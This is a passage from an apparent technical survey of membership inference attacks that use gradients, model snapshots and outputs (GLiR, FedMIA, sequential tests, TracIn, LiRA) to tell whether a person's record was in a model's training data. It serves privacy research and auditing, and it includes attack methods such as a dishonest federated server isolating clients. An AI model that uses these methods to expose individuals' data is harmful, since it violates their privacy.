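However, the rule that a record is a member if subtracting its gradient shortens the update only works when the update is a sum. The average of the three gradients is (1, 0.67, 1.33, 0), and subtracting the first record's gradient from it nearly doubles the squared length, from 3.2 to 6.2. An attacker who sees an average must first multiply it by the number of records, and the right scale is harder to guess when the client trains for several steps. The cosine attack avoids this problem because an angle does not depend on length.

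Li, Li and Ribeiro also increased the number of parameters in the model without changing the type of network. The attacks generally became more effective, as one would expect from the formula √(d/n).

Measuring angles between pairs of gradients can make the attacks look less prone to false alarms than they are. Suppose a non-member's gradient has an average cosine of 0.01 with the 1,000 gradients in a batch, all of equal length. That cosine is hard to tell from zero on a chart, but it adds ten times as much to the dot product with the batch's average gradient as a member's own copy does, which is only a thousandth of its squared length. A non-member that resembles the batch slightly more than usual can therefore outscore a member, so an attacker has to know what score each candidate would get if it were not in the data.

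*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a non-member would score by using the updates the server already receives from the other clients, which were probably computed without the candidate record. The attacker scores the candidate on those updates and checks whether its score on the target client's update is unusually high by comparison. The method also combines information from several rounds of training, and Bai and colleagues report that the two changes together made the attack significantly more effective.

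All these attackers follow the training rules. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2022) showed in *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* that a dishonest server can detect a record in the training data of a ReLU network without a statistical test. The server adds neurons that only the target record activates, then checks after a single training step whether their parameters have changed.

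### The gradient likelihood-ratio test

*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) derives the best possible test. It is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed average is if the candidate was in the batch with how probable it is if the candidate was not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, no other test with the same false-positive rate finds more members.

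Both probabilities have simple formulas if the average of a large batch has a normal distribution. Let μ be the average gradient over the whole population and Σ the covariance matrix of individual gradients. Without the candidate, the batch average u has mean μ and covariance Σ/n. With the candidate in the batch, the mean moves a fraction 1/n of the way from μ towards g, and the covariance shrinks slightly because one of the n gradients is fixed.

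The attack that follows from this is called GLiR, for gradient likelihood ratio. The attacker needs the average gradient, the batch size, the current parameters and a supply of records from the same population, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of the sample records at the current parameters, and estimate μ and Σ from them.
2. Compute the candidate's gradient g.
3. Measure how unusual the candidate is, using K = (g − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − μ).
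4. Measure how far the candidate is from the batch average, using S = (n − 1) × (u − g)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − g).
5. Work out how likely it is that a non-member with the same K would be at least this close to the average. If the probability is very low, accuse the candidate of being a member.

K and S are squared Mahalanobis distances, apart from the factor of n − 1 in S. A Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction, so small differences still count where the gradients vary little. If gradients have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a gradient that differs from the average by (10, 0.5) is 1 standard deviation away in the first direction and 5 in the second, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1 + 25 = 26. A gradient that differs by (20, 0) is about twice as far from the average in Euclidean distance, but its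 squared Mahalanobis distance is only 4.

S works as a test because a member shifts the average slightly towards itself. The probability in the last step comes from the non-central chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared normal variables whose means are not all zero. The attacker needs no shadow models because the formula gives the distribution that shadow models would otherwise be used to estimate.

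For large n and d, the separation that this test achieves is:

separation = (d + (2n − 1) × K) ÷ (n × √(2d + 4nK))

For a large batch this is close to √(K/n). A typical record has K of about d, which gives √(d/n) again, so an attacker will struggle when the batch is large compared with the number of trained parameters. Leemann and colleagues point out that ordinary SGD then gives some protection against membership inference without added noise. But this protection covers only records whose K stays below some limit, and an extreme outlier can shift the average enough to be detected at any realistic batch size.

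### How the test did on real gradients

Leemann and colleagues tested GLiR on an image classifier, a model of shopping records and a model that predicts income from census data. They trained only 650 to 2,580 parameters of each model, and each batch contained the entire training set of 500 to 1,970 records. They chose these sizes so that the predicted separation was 1.14 for all three models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best possible test with that separation finds about 12% of members.

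On simulated gradients with a known mean and covariance, the attack matched the prediction closely. It was weaker on real gradients, which Leemann and colleagues attributed to errors in estimating μ and the inverse of Σ. The inverse is especially sensitive because, in a direction where gradients vary little, underestimating the variance makes its inverse very large. The experiments also used only a few thousand parameters, which are much easier to handle than the millions in a full network. They therefore support the theory but do not show that an attacker can reach a separation of 32 on a large model.

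GLiR still outperformed the loss-based likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues on the same models, and was up to ten times as reliable. The loss-based attack did not work after five training steps and only slowly began to work on models trained for longer. It depends on the model having learned its training records better than other records, which takes time, whereas each record's gradient is part of the averaged update from the first step. Using all five updates instead of one helped GLiR only slightly.

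The normality assumption rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws with finite variance is close to normal even if the draws are not. The assumption worked well in simulations. Uniformly distributed gradients gave almost the same results as normal ones, the approximation began to lose accuracy only when the batch was as small as 5, and gradients with 2 entries caused only minor errors.

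It is less certain that real networks meet the theorem's finite-variance condition. Researchers have disagreed about whether the noise in SGD is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the tails were heavy enough, the variance would not be finite and the theorem would not apply. In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) ran formal statistical tests and found heavy tails when they compared the gradient's entries across parameters, but usually not in the noise from drawing random batches, which is the only noise that matters for GLiR.

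A harder problem is that the theorem describes what happens in a fixed number of dimensions as the batch grows, so it guarantees nothing about the joint distribution of a million entries when the batch has only 1,000 records. In practice, an attacker can get around this by setting the threshold from the scores of many known non-members instead of relying on the formula for the false-positive rate. This requires only more sample records, although a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs several thousand of them.

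### Why some records are easier to detect

The separation of √(K/n) means that risk varies from record to record, even within one batch. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, studied this difference for the simplest case, an attacker who sees the average of a dataset and tests for one fixed person. They define a leakage score for each person:

leakage score = squared Mahalanobis distance from the population average ÷ n

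The log-likelihood ratio then has a normal distribution. Its mean is minus half the leakage score if the person is absent and plus half the score if they are present, and its variance equals the score in both cases. The two means are therefore separated by the square root of the score, measured in standard deviations. The score averages d/n over the population, which gives the formula for a typical record.

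Suppose an average covers 1,000 people with 5,000 yes-or-no attributes, and 10% of the population has each attribute. The variance of each attribute is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A person who has the attribute differs from the average by 0.9, which adds 0.81/0.09 = 9 to their squared distance. A person without it differs by 0.1, which adds only 0.11. The table shows the results for three people at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

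| Person | Leakage score | Separation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has none of the attributes | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1% |
| Has about 10% of them, like most people | 5 | 2.2 | 20% |
| Has all of them | 45 | 6.7 | almost 100% |

The last person is an extreme case, but in general, someone with many rare characteristics can be detected with near certainty from an average that reveals little about most of the people in it.

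Azize and Basu ran simulations with the same number of people and attributes, using the easiest target, the hardest one and a random one. Member and non-member scores were further apart for the easy target than for the hard one, and the measured detection rates closely followed the formula. Their proof assumes that the attributes are independent, which gradient entries are not. The published version of the paper, *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (Azize and Basu, 2025), adds an attack that uses the covariance between attributes and improves on the plain dot product.

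For a training update, the relevant distance is that of the record's gradient rather than the record itself. A patient record with ordinary measurements can have a very unusual gradient if someone entered the wrong diagnosis, because the network's prediction is then far from the label. If the network has learned to handle unusual measurements, records that contain them can have unremarkable gradients. The distance also changes during training, so the same record can be easy to detect in one update and hard to detect in another.

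Azize and Basu therefore suggest that auditors choose canaries whose gradients have a large Mahalanobis distance. A test with average records would understate the risk to the most exposed people.

The attack weakens gradually if the attacker has a slightly wrong version of the record, such as a patient's weight from an earlier hospital visit. The separation shrinks by a factor equal to the cosine between the attacker's version and the true one, both measured from the population average and corrected for the spread in each direction. With a cosine of 0.8, the chance of detecting the typical person in the table falls from 20% to about 10%, so partial or outdated information about someone can still be enough.

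By the same calculation, a candidate's score rises if a record in the batch closely resembles the candidate, even if the candidate was never in the data. A high score may therefore mean only that the batch included a very similar record, such as a twin's or the same patient's under a second record number.

### When gradients look alike

Close resemblance between records can also protect them. The standard guarantee of DP-SGD covers any record in any dataset. *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead examines how much training a network with DP-SGD reveals about a specific record in a specific dataset.

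Suppose 200 records in a dataset produce almost the same gradient, and a random batch usually contains several of them. If one of the 200 is missing, another will often take its place, and the update will be nearly the same. An observer can tell that a record of this kind was in the batch, but not which one. The analysis measures how much a record changes the update across many possible batches, and averages over the models that training is likely to pass through instead of using the worst case.

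On common benchmark datasets, many records were better protected than the standard guarantee implies, and for some of them epsilon was more than ten times smaller. Attackers who see only the outputs of training with or without such a record cannot detect it by any method. Records that the network classified correctly were better protected than those it got wrong, which is consistent with the error signal shrinking as the network learns an example.

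A record's protection under this analysis depends on the rest of the dataset, so a hospital could not promise a patient that protection in advance. If similar patients withdrew their data, those who remained would be easier to detect.

The finding that many gradients look alike is consistent with the finding that gradients of different examples are nearly at right angles, because short gradients are close together whatever their directions. Two gradients of length 0.01 at right angles are only 0.014 apart. If the training program adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, as DP-SGD might, nobody can reliably tell them apart.

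Without added noise, only the variation among the other gradients in the batch hides a short gradient. If the network has learned those examples too, their gradients are also short, and the record's gradient can be as far from typical in Mahalanobis distance as it was at the start of training. Thudi and colleagues' results therefore do not apply to an attacker who sees the exact average gradient of a network trained in the ordinary way.

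## What repeated updates add

The tests in the previous section use a single update, but training usually takes thousands. A record used in every epoch affects the parameters each time, giving an attacker who observes the updates more evidence. An attacker with successive snapshots of a model can also subtract one from the next to isolate what changed between them. A record that is undetectable among the million used to train a finished model may be easy to detect among the hundred added last week.

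### The same record in round after round

Suppose that one round of training separates members from non-members by 0.5 standard deviations. That is too little to accuse anyone, since at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the attack finds only 0.5% of members. The attacker can average the scores from several rounds, which keeps the signal and shrinks the noise. How far the noise shrinks depends on how much it differs between rounds. If the noise in any two rounds has correlation r, then after R rounds:

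separation = separation after one round × √(R ÷ (1 + (R − 1) × r))

After 25 rounds, if the noise is independent between rounds, the separation rises to 2.5 and the attack finds 28% of members. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between rounds, the separation rises only to 0.7 and the attack still finds less than 1%.

The noise comes from the other records in the batch. If a client trains on the same records every round and its model changes slowly, those records produce nearly the same gradients each time, so the correlation between the noise in different updates is close to 1. This is probably why Leemann and colleagues, whose batches contained the entire training set, gained little from using five updates instead of one. The noise varies more between updates when batches are small and random and observations are far apart.

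Nasr and colleagues' attack on federated learning used snapshots of each client's model from only five epochs, because their hardware could not handle more. Four clients trained an AlexNet classifier on CIFAR-100, and the attacker was a server that followed the training protocol. For each candidate image, the server computed the gradients, the loss and the outputs of several layers on all five snapshots of a client's model, then fed them to a neural network it had trained to recognise members. To train that network, the server had to already know half of the client's 30,000 images, which few real attackers would.

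Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021), in *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, replaced the gradients with one number per snapshot, the score that the model gives to the correct label. This score changes differently over time for members and non-members. Their attack network took up 1 MB instead of about 1,050 MB and needed about 200,000 times fewer operations. The table shows the accuracy of both attacks on AlexNet, measured on equal numbers of members and non-members.

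| Epochs observed | Gradients, losses and outputs | Score for the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 57.4% | 64.0% |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| 100, 150, 200, 250, 300 | 85.1% | 89.5% |

Nasr and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in what the network learns during training. It learns general features in early epochs, which it could have learned from any similar images, and fits the outliers in later ones. The late snapshots are also further apart, so the comparison does not separate the effect of later training from that of wider spacing. Zari and colleagues add that the client's model was overfitted by then and that the server might have stopped training sooner. At the end, the model classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 36% of new ones. The attack accuracy of 85% or 90% was therefore measured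 on a model that had probably trained for longer than was useful.

On shopping records, however, the attack without gradients reached only 60.1%, against 72.4% for the attack with them, and watching 30 epochs instead of five raised it only to 62.3%. The shopping model was much less overfitted, with 93% accuracy on its training data and 82% on new data, so its outputs may have revealed less than its gradients did. This explanation is uncertain, because on CIFAR-100 the attack without gradients was also ahead in the early epochs, before the model had overfitted much.

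A client sees only the combined model, in which everyone's updates are mixed. Nasr and colleagues measured how well one client could detect the images of the others as the number of clients grew:

| Clients, including the attacker | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 89.0% |
| 3 | 78.1% |
| 4 | 76.7% |
| 5 | 67.2% |

Averaging should produce this trend, but the exact figures are less certain. The paper reports 73.1% elsewhere for what appears to be the same four-client experiment. CIFAR-100 also has too few images to give each client 30,000 of its own, so the clients' data overlapped. An image held by several clients affects the combined model several times per round, so accuracy might have fallen faster with separate data.

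Watching repeated updates did not always help the attack. On hospital records, the server's attack reached 66.4% after watching five epochs, slightly less than the 68.3% that the same kind of attack reached on one finished model trained without other clients.

### When the attacker interferes

A participant can learn more by interfering with the training. Suppose a client wants to know whether anyone else holds a certain record. It alters its own contribution so that the shared model does worse on that record. If another client has the record, that client's next round of training sharply reduces the error. If nobody has it, the error stays high. Repeating this over many rounds widens the gap between members and non-members.

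A server can do the same, and it can also isolate one client from the others by returning that client's own model instead of the shared one. The client then unknowingly trains alone, so averaging no longer hides its data. With AlexNet, Nasr and colleagues found that interference raised an attacking client's accuracy from 73.1% to 76.3%. The server's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 88.2% when it disturbed the model, to 89.0% when it isolated the client, and to 92.1% when it did both. The gain was larger on shopping records, where the server's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.5%.

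Later work on rule-following attackers mostly followed the approach of Zari and colleagues. Bai and colleagues distinguish attacks on the updates themselves from trend-based attacks, which track a quantity such as the loss over many rounds. According to *United We Defend* (2026), trend-based attacks perform better, and one lightweight version uses only the rate at which a record's loss or the model's confidence changes between snapshots. The advantage of trend-based attacks depends on the record being present in every round, because most snapshots contain no new evidence about a record that enters only once.

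### Subtracting one snapshot from the next

If nine patients weigh 70 kg on average, and the average is 72 kg after a tenth joins, the tenth weighs 10 × 72 − 9 × 70 = 90 kg. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, apply this arithmetic to larger groups. Suppose an organisation publishes the average of 10,000 records with 2,000 independent attributes each, then adds 100 records and publishes the new average. For an attacker who has only the second average, the separation for one record is √(2,000/10,100), or 0.44, and the attack finds 0.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker who has both averages can calculate the average of the 100 new records alone, which raises the separation to √(2,000/100), or 4.5. The attack then finds 92% of the new members at the same false-positive rate.

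An attacker who sees only a network's outputs cannot subtract its old parameters from its new ones. But the attacker can run an ordinary membership attack on both the old and new models and compare the scores by difference or ratio. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on four datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, attack accuracy rose from 52% with one model to 79% with access to updated models. Combining the two attacks' yes-or-no verdicts instead of their scores gave no improvement.

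The attack also worked better when the new records came from a noticeably different population from the old ones, which is a common reason for updating a model. Retraining on all the data leaked less than training on the new records alone when few records arrived, but more when many did. Owners of production systems often update on a schedule, such as daily for news recommendations or weekly for product recommendations, so an attacker may be able to collect many pairs of model versions from before and after an update.

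Nasr and colleagues ran a similar test with access to the parameters. They trained models on 60% of the data, fine-tuned them on the remaining 40% and gave the attacker both versions. The attacker distinguished members from non-members with 67% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the original training records from those added in fine-tuning with only 58% to 64% accuracy.

### The one step that matters

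*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) derives the best possible test for an attacker who sees a series of snapshots. In the simplest setting, batches of n records arrive one after another, and after each batch the owner publishes the average of all records so far. As in the usual membership game, a coin toss decides whether the target replaces one record, here in batch t. The attacker knows the target and t and sees every published average.

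The best test is again a likelihood-ratio test, and here the ratio is a product with one factor for each step from one average to the next. Before step t, the target has not entered, so the factors are the same in both cases. After step t, the target's influence is already part of the previous average, which the attacker has seen, and the new batch contains nothing related to the target. All these factors equal 1 and cancel. Only step t remains, and there the attacker can recover the mean of the new batch exactly:

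batch mean = t × average after t batches − (t − 1) × average after t − 1 batches

Michel and colleagues describe an isolation property, under which the strength of the test depends on the batch size and how unusual the target is, but not on when the target entered or how many batches followed.

An attacker who sees only the last average lacks this advantage. Suppose records have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the target has a value of 5 and each batch holds 10 records. The target shifts its batch mean by 0.5. Means of 10 records have a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.32, so the shift is 1.6 standard deviations. After ten batches, the target shifts the average of all 100 records by only 0.05. That average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the shift is 0.5 standard deviations. The table also gives the chance of detection at a false-positive rate of 1%.

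| What the attacker uses | Shift in standard deviations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the target's batch (10 records) | 1.6 | 22% |
| Final average after 10 batches (100 records) | 0.5 | 3% |
| Final average after 100 batches (1,000 records) | 0.16 | 1.5% |

In 50,000 simulated runs with a target at this distance and batches of this size, the sequential test again kept its power as more batches arrived, while the test on the final average lost power.

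An attacker who doesn't know when the target might have entered loses much of this advantage. Testing all ten steps and taking the highest score gives ten chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, the attacker has to hold each test to about 0.1%, which lowers the chance of detection from 22% to about 6%, still twice as good as using the final average. In practice, an attacker may know the time from a subscription date or the round in which a federated client took part.

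The same reasoning applies to a record that appears in several batches. If the attacker knows which steps would include the record, and the other records are new each time, the logarithms of the separate ratios add up. A target in four batches produces a separation of 3.2, compared with 1.6 for one batch, and the chance of detection rises to about 80%.

Records can also leave the training data, for example when a user asks a company to delete them. In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to infer both entry and exit from model outputs alone, for records that may come and go more than once. They imagine a service that trains on recent queries. If someone's questions about an illness enter the model and later leave after a deletion request, an attacker who recovers the dates learns roughly when the person was ill. Their attack feeds the model's confidence at every snapshot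 into a network that processes the series in both directions. Comparing only pairs of neighbouring snapshots can produce impossible histories, such as a record that leaves before it has entered.

This is consistent with the isolation property, which concerns one entry at a known time and an attacker who sees exact averages. When dates are unknown and outputs are noisy, the rest of the series helps rule out mistakes. The series cannot reveal a record that enters and leaves between two snapshots, because the record affects neither one.

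### From averages to trained networks

For SGD, Michel and colleagues replace the batch mean with the batch's average gradient, u, which the attacker works out from the snapshots before and after a step. As in GLiR, g is the target's gradient, and the attacker estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the population's gradients from other records. The main part of the score is:

score = (u − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − μ)

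This is the dot product from the single-update test, with the common direction removed and each direction measured in units of its own variation. If batch gradients are normally distributed, only the step at which the target entered contributes, as with averages.

Isolation fails if the target returns in later steps, if the attacker lacks the parameters from just before the target entered, or if the optimiser carries over information from earlier gradients. At least one of these is often true in ordinary training, since records return in every epoch and popular optimisers keep running averages of past gradients. The theory fits a model that its owner occasionally updates with new data better than a model trained in one long run.

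The researchers tested the score by auditing models they had trained with DP-SGD. An audit turns an attack's success into a lower bound on epsilon. If the attack finds 5% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, epsilon must be at least about ln(5), or 1.6, because a smaller epsilon would rule out a ratio that high.

Their main audit used a single-layer classifier of Fashion-MNIST images with an epsilon of 8. They split 2,500 training steps into five phases with separate data and released a snapshot after each phase. From 1,000 real images, they chose the one with the most unusual gradient as a canary and inserted it in the last phase. They repeated the game 1,900 times and computed the bounds at 98% confidence.

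| Attack | What it uses | AUC | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential gradient score | Parameters before and after the canary's phase | 0.623 | 0.49 |
| Highest gradient score | Parameters at all snapshots, phase unknown | 0.608 | 0.41 |
| Loss difference | Canary's loss before and after its phase | 0.534 | 0.10 |
| LiRA | Outputs of the final model | 0.509 | 0.00 |

The ranking supports the theory, but the best bound is still far below 8. Part of the gap may be real protection, since the guarantee covers attackers who see more than five snapshots. The attack also had weaknesses. It treated the 500 steps of each phase as a single step, and it estimated the covariance of 7,850 parameters from only 1,000 gradients at the start of training, so the estimate missed variation in most directions.

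The score did far better without added noise. In a separate test on the same pictures, the researchers pre-trained the classifier on one part of the data and then observed ten updates on another. The score separated members from non-members with an AUC of about 1.0, compared with 0.80 for the total fall in the canary's loss from the first snapshot to the last. With noise at an epsilon of 1, the score's AUC dropped to 0.60. The trained part of the network was small in every experiment, at most a single hidden layer of 128 units or the last layer of a larger network, so these results do not show how the test would perform on a large model.

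When a canary entered training affected the audits, although entry time makes no difference for averages. In the main audit, canaries that entered later gave tighter bounds. The researchers think the signal is strongest once the population's average gradient has become small. In a simple linear regression, however, the score was about equally strong at every step. It is still unknown how an auditor should choose the best entry time in advance.

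### When later training wears the trace away

Training with a constant learning rate gives older records less weight, whereas a running average weights all records equally. Suppose a program estimates an average by moving 10% of the way towards each new record. Each later step shrinks an old record's contribution by 10%, so 35% of it remains after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50.

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, measured this effect in neural networks. They count a record as forgotten after k further training steps if an attack then does no better than a chosen level, such as guessing. They trained one model with a set of inserted records and one without, continued training both on the same ordinary data, and checked at intervals whether an attacker could still tell which model had seen the inserted records.

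Researchers inserted a batch of images ten times at epoch 50 while training an image classifier on ImageNet. The attack's precision was very high right afterwards and fell to about 65% over the next ten epochs, or some 50,000 steps. In a speech recogniser, they repeated each canary 20 times and dropped all of them after 50,000 steps, when the true canary ranked on average in the top 1 in 16,000 of possible secrets. It was in the top 1 in 50 after 10,000 more steps, and in the top 1 in 4 after another 40,000. A language model with 110 million parameters lost all detectable trace of its canaries, which were random strings of tokens, within 10,000 steps.

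Repeated records remained detectable for longer. With ten repeats, the precision of the attack on the image classifier took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70%, but for images inserted once it was below 70% after only 200 steps. Images that were hard for the network to classify also remained detectable for longer, as did images inserted just before the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its value, because later steps were then a tenth of the size and did less to undo their effect. Model size made little difference.

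Forgetting happens because the attacker does not know what came afterwards in training. A simulated attacker who knew the whole training set and the order of the batches could rerun the training with and without the record and compare the results with the real model. For a small classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST, this attack was 97% accurate on records from epoch 5 even after 95 more epochs. The record's trace was tiny but still present, and only unpredictable variation can hide a trace that small.

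For the task of estimating a mean from randomly drawn records, they proved a bound. Two training runs start identically, take one step on opposite records v and −v, and then continue on random data. After k further steps, the distance between the two distributions of results, measured by a quantity called the Rényi divergence, is at most:

2α ÷ k × vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Here α sets how heavily the measure weighs rare outcomes. The last factor is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which also determines how detectable a record is in a single update, so the influence of unusual records can take longer to fade.

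Forgetting is not guaranteed. In k-means clustering, a method that sorts data into groups, the researchers built a case in which one outlier decided how the groups formed. More data never changed the grouping, and an attacker could detect the outlier with 97% accuracy. The researchers measured forgetting in neural networks with known attacks, and a better attack might detect examples that those attacks missed.

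Forgetting protects a record only from an attacker who sees the model after later training. An attacker who kept the snapshots from just before and just after the record was used can subtract one from the other, and later training doesn't change the result. Forgetting also does little to protect private data used to fine-tune a public model, because that data comes last in training. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that samples from later batches tended to be easier to detect, although vulnerability also varied widely within a batch.

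### Tracing predictions back through the snapshots

Finding which training records shaped a prediction takes almost the same arithmetic as a membership attack. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which estimates how much training on one record, z, reduced the loss on another, z′.

A small step on z lowers the loss on z′ by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding this up over training gives:

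influence of z on z′ = sum over steps that used z of (learning rate ÷ batch size) × g(z) · g(z′)

A positive total means that z helped the model with z′, and a negative one means that it hurt.

When z and z′ are both the record (2, 1) from the earlier one-layer network, the initial gradient has a squared length of 3, so the first step at a learning rate of 0.1 should lower the loss by 0.3. The loss actually falls by 0.26 because the gradient shrinks during the step. Over ten steps, the estimates add up to 0.70, while the loss falls by 0.61. The first three steps account for about three-quarters of the estimated total.

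The total influence of a batch on one candidate is the learning rate times the dot product of the candidate's gradient with the batch's average gradient. This equals the simple membership score multiplied by a constant. If the candidate was in the batch, the total includes the candidate's influence on itself, and this extra term reveals its membership.

Computing every step would mean replaying the whole training run, so the practical version, TracInCP, uses only saved snapshots. At each snapshot, it computes both gradients and takes their dot product, then adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate. Garima and colleagues checked the approximations on a classifier of handwritten digits. The predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the real change. Using snapshots was less exact, but accuracy improved with more of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*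 (2026), a recent review, still lists the reliance on selected snapshots as a possible source of error.

Skipping steps has one advantage. In the exact version, two identical records almost always get different scores because the program uses them at different moments, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). TracInCP gives them the same score, which is closer to their average influence over many possible training runs. But TracInCP therefore cannot tell which record came from which batch, whereas a test on the right pair of snapshots could.

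A record's influence on itself, or self-influence, is a good way to find labelling errors, because a mislabelled record keeps a large gradient and the model has to change a lot to learn it. Garima and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the images by self-influence at several snapshots of the model. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two other methods. A membership attacker would also find these records the easiest to identify.

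But a high influence score is not evidence of membership, because the method can score any record, and one the model never saw will score highly if its gradient points in a common direction. TracIn is designed for users who already know the training set, and it makes none of the corrections for typical gradients that a membership test needs.

The most useful snapshots also differ between the two tasks. On the digits, one snapshot from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last one did, because by the end the loss had levelled off and the gradients were small. For the server observing AlexNet's training, the late snapshots were the useful ones, because by then the network had begun to respond differently to its training images than to other images.

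## What a finished model's gradients show about its training data

Someone who downloads a trained model usually doesn't have the updates or snapshots from its training. But a record's gradient at the final parameters still depends slightly on whether the record was in the training data.

### Why training leaves members with smaller gradients

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and learns the average of its training data. Its loss on a record x is half the square of w − x, so the gradient is w − x. Nine records average 0 and a tenth has the value 5. If the model trains on all ten, w settles at 0.5 and the tenth record's gradient is −4.5. If it trains on only the other nine, w settles at 0 and the tenth record's gradient is −5. Training on the record shrinks its gradient by 10%.

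The effect grows with the number of parameters per record. Consider a linear regression with d parameters, n training records, normally distributed inputs and noise of variance 1 in the target values. The squared error averages 1 − d/n on training records and 1 + d/(n − d − 1) on new ones. With 1,000 records and 10 parameters, the averages are 0.99 and 1.01, so the error barely helps an attacker tell training records from new ones. With 500 parameters, the averages are 0.5 and 2. The gradient is proportional to the error times the input, so it shrinks with the error.

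Neural networks often have more parameters than training records and can fit nearly all of them. Each SGD step lowers the loss on the records in the batch, which pushes their gradients towards zero. The loss on other records falls only through what the network learns about the population in general. Nasr and colleagues tracked the length of the last layer's gradient while a network trained on shopping records. It fell over the epochs for training records but not for other records.

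A small gradient does not prove that a record was in the training data, however, because an easy record has a small gradient whether or not the network trained on it. A mislabelled training record can also keep a large gradient.

### How much gradients add to outputs

Nasr and colleagues also attacked finished models. They used the same kind of neural network as in their federated tests, trained on gradients, layer outputs and losses. For the CIFAR-100 photographs, they attacked classifiers that other people had trained and published. The attacker knew 25,000 of the 50,000 training images. The table shows the attack's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

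| Model and data | Model's accuracy on training data | On new data | Attack using outputs | Attack using gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, photographs | 99% | 44% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, photographs | 89% | 73% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet, photographs | 100% | 82% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Small network, hospital records | 81.6% | 52% | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Small network, shopping records | 100% | 80% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

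The 67.7% given here for the attack on DenseNet's outputs comes from the paper's detailed results, which list all five models together. The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure, 54.5%. Gradients add 6.6 percentage points over the 67.7% figure, but almost 20 over the one in the introduction.

Gradients improved the attack least on AlexNet, which is so overfitted that its outputs already distinguish many members. They improved it most on DenseNet, which classified the photographs most accurately. DenseNet and ResNet have similar gaps between accuracy on training data and on new data, 18 and 16 points, yet the gradient attack was 10 points more accurate on DenseNet. Nasr and colleagues point to size as the likely reason, since DenseNet has 25.6 million parameters and ResNet has 1.7 million.

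On AlexNet, the last layer's gradient alone gave 75.1% accuracy. Accuracy dropped with each earlier layer, to 72.6% for the fourth from last, and combining the four layers barely improved on the last one. Early layers learn simple features that suit any image, while the last layers have more capacity to fit particular images. The last layer's gradient is the error signal times the layer's input. Anyone with the outputs and the label already has the error signal, so the gradient adds only the input, which may be why the gain on AlexNet was so small. The ranking of layers may not hold generally. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) cites a study by DeAlcala and colleagues in which layers near the input were noticeably more revealing.

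Few attackers know half the training data, so Nasr and colleagues also built a version of the attack that needs no known members. It compresses each candidate's features into one number, sorts the candidates into two clusters and labels the cluster with smaller gradients as members. This reached 75.0% accuracy on AlexNet and 71.2% on DenseNet, but it requires a pool of candidates that includes many members.

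All these figures are average accuracies, and later work mostly found that the gradient norm does not help an attacker confidently identify anyone's data as part of the training set.

### LiRA: judging each record by its own standard

Carlini and colleagues built LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack mentioned earlier, to correct for how hard each record is. It works as follows:

1. Train many shadow models on random halves of a pool of similar data, so that about half of the models train on any given candidate.
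2. For each shadow model, take the probability p that it gives to the candidate's correct class, and convert it to log(p ÷ (1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the candidate and another to the values from models that did not.
4. Compute the same value for the target model, and divide its probability density under the "trained" distribution by its density under the "not trained" one.

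The conversion in step 2 spreads out probabilities that bunch up near 1. It turns 0.9 into 2.2, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9, and the converted values are roughly normally distributed.

Suppose the target model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, which is about 3 on this scale, for two candidate records, one hard and one easy. For the hard record, the shadow models average −1 when trained without it and 3 when trained with it. For the easy record, they average 5 without it and 6 with it. If every distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio is about 3,000 for the hard record and 0.08 for the easy one. The same output is therefore strong evidence that the hard record was in the training data and evidence that the easy one was not. An attack with a single threshold on the loss would classify both records the same way.

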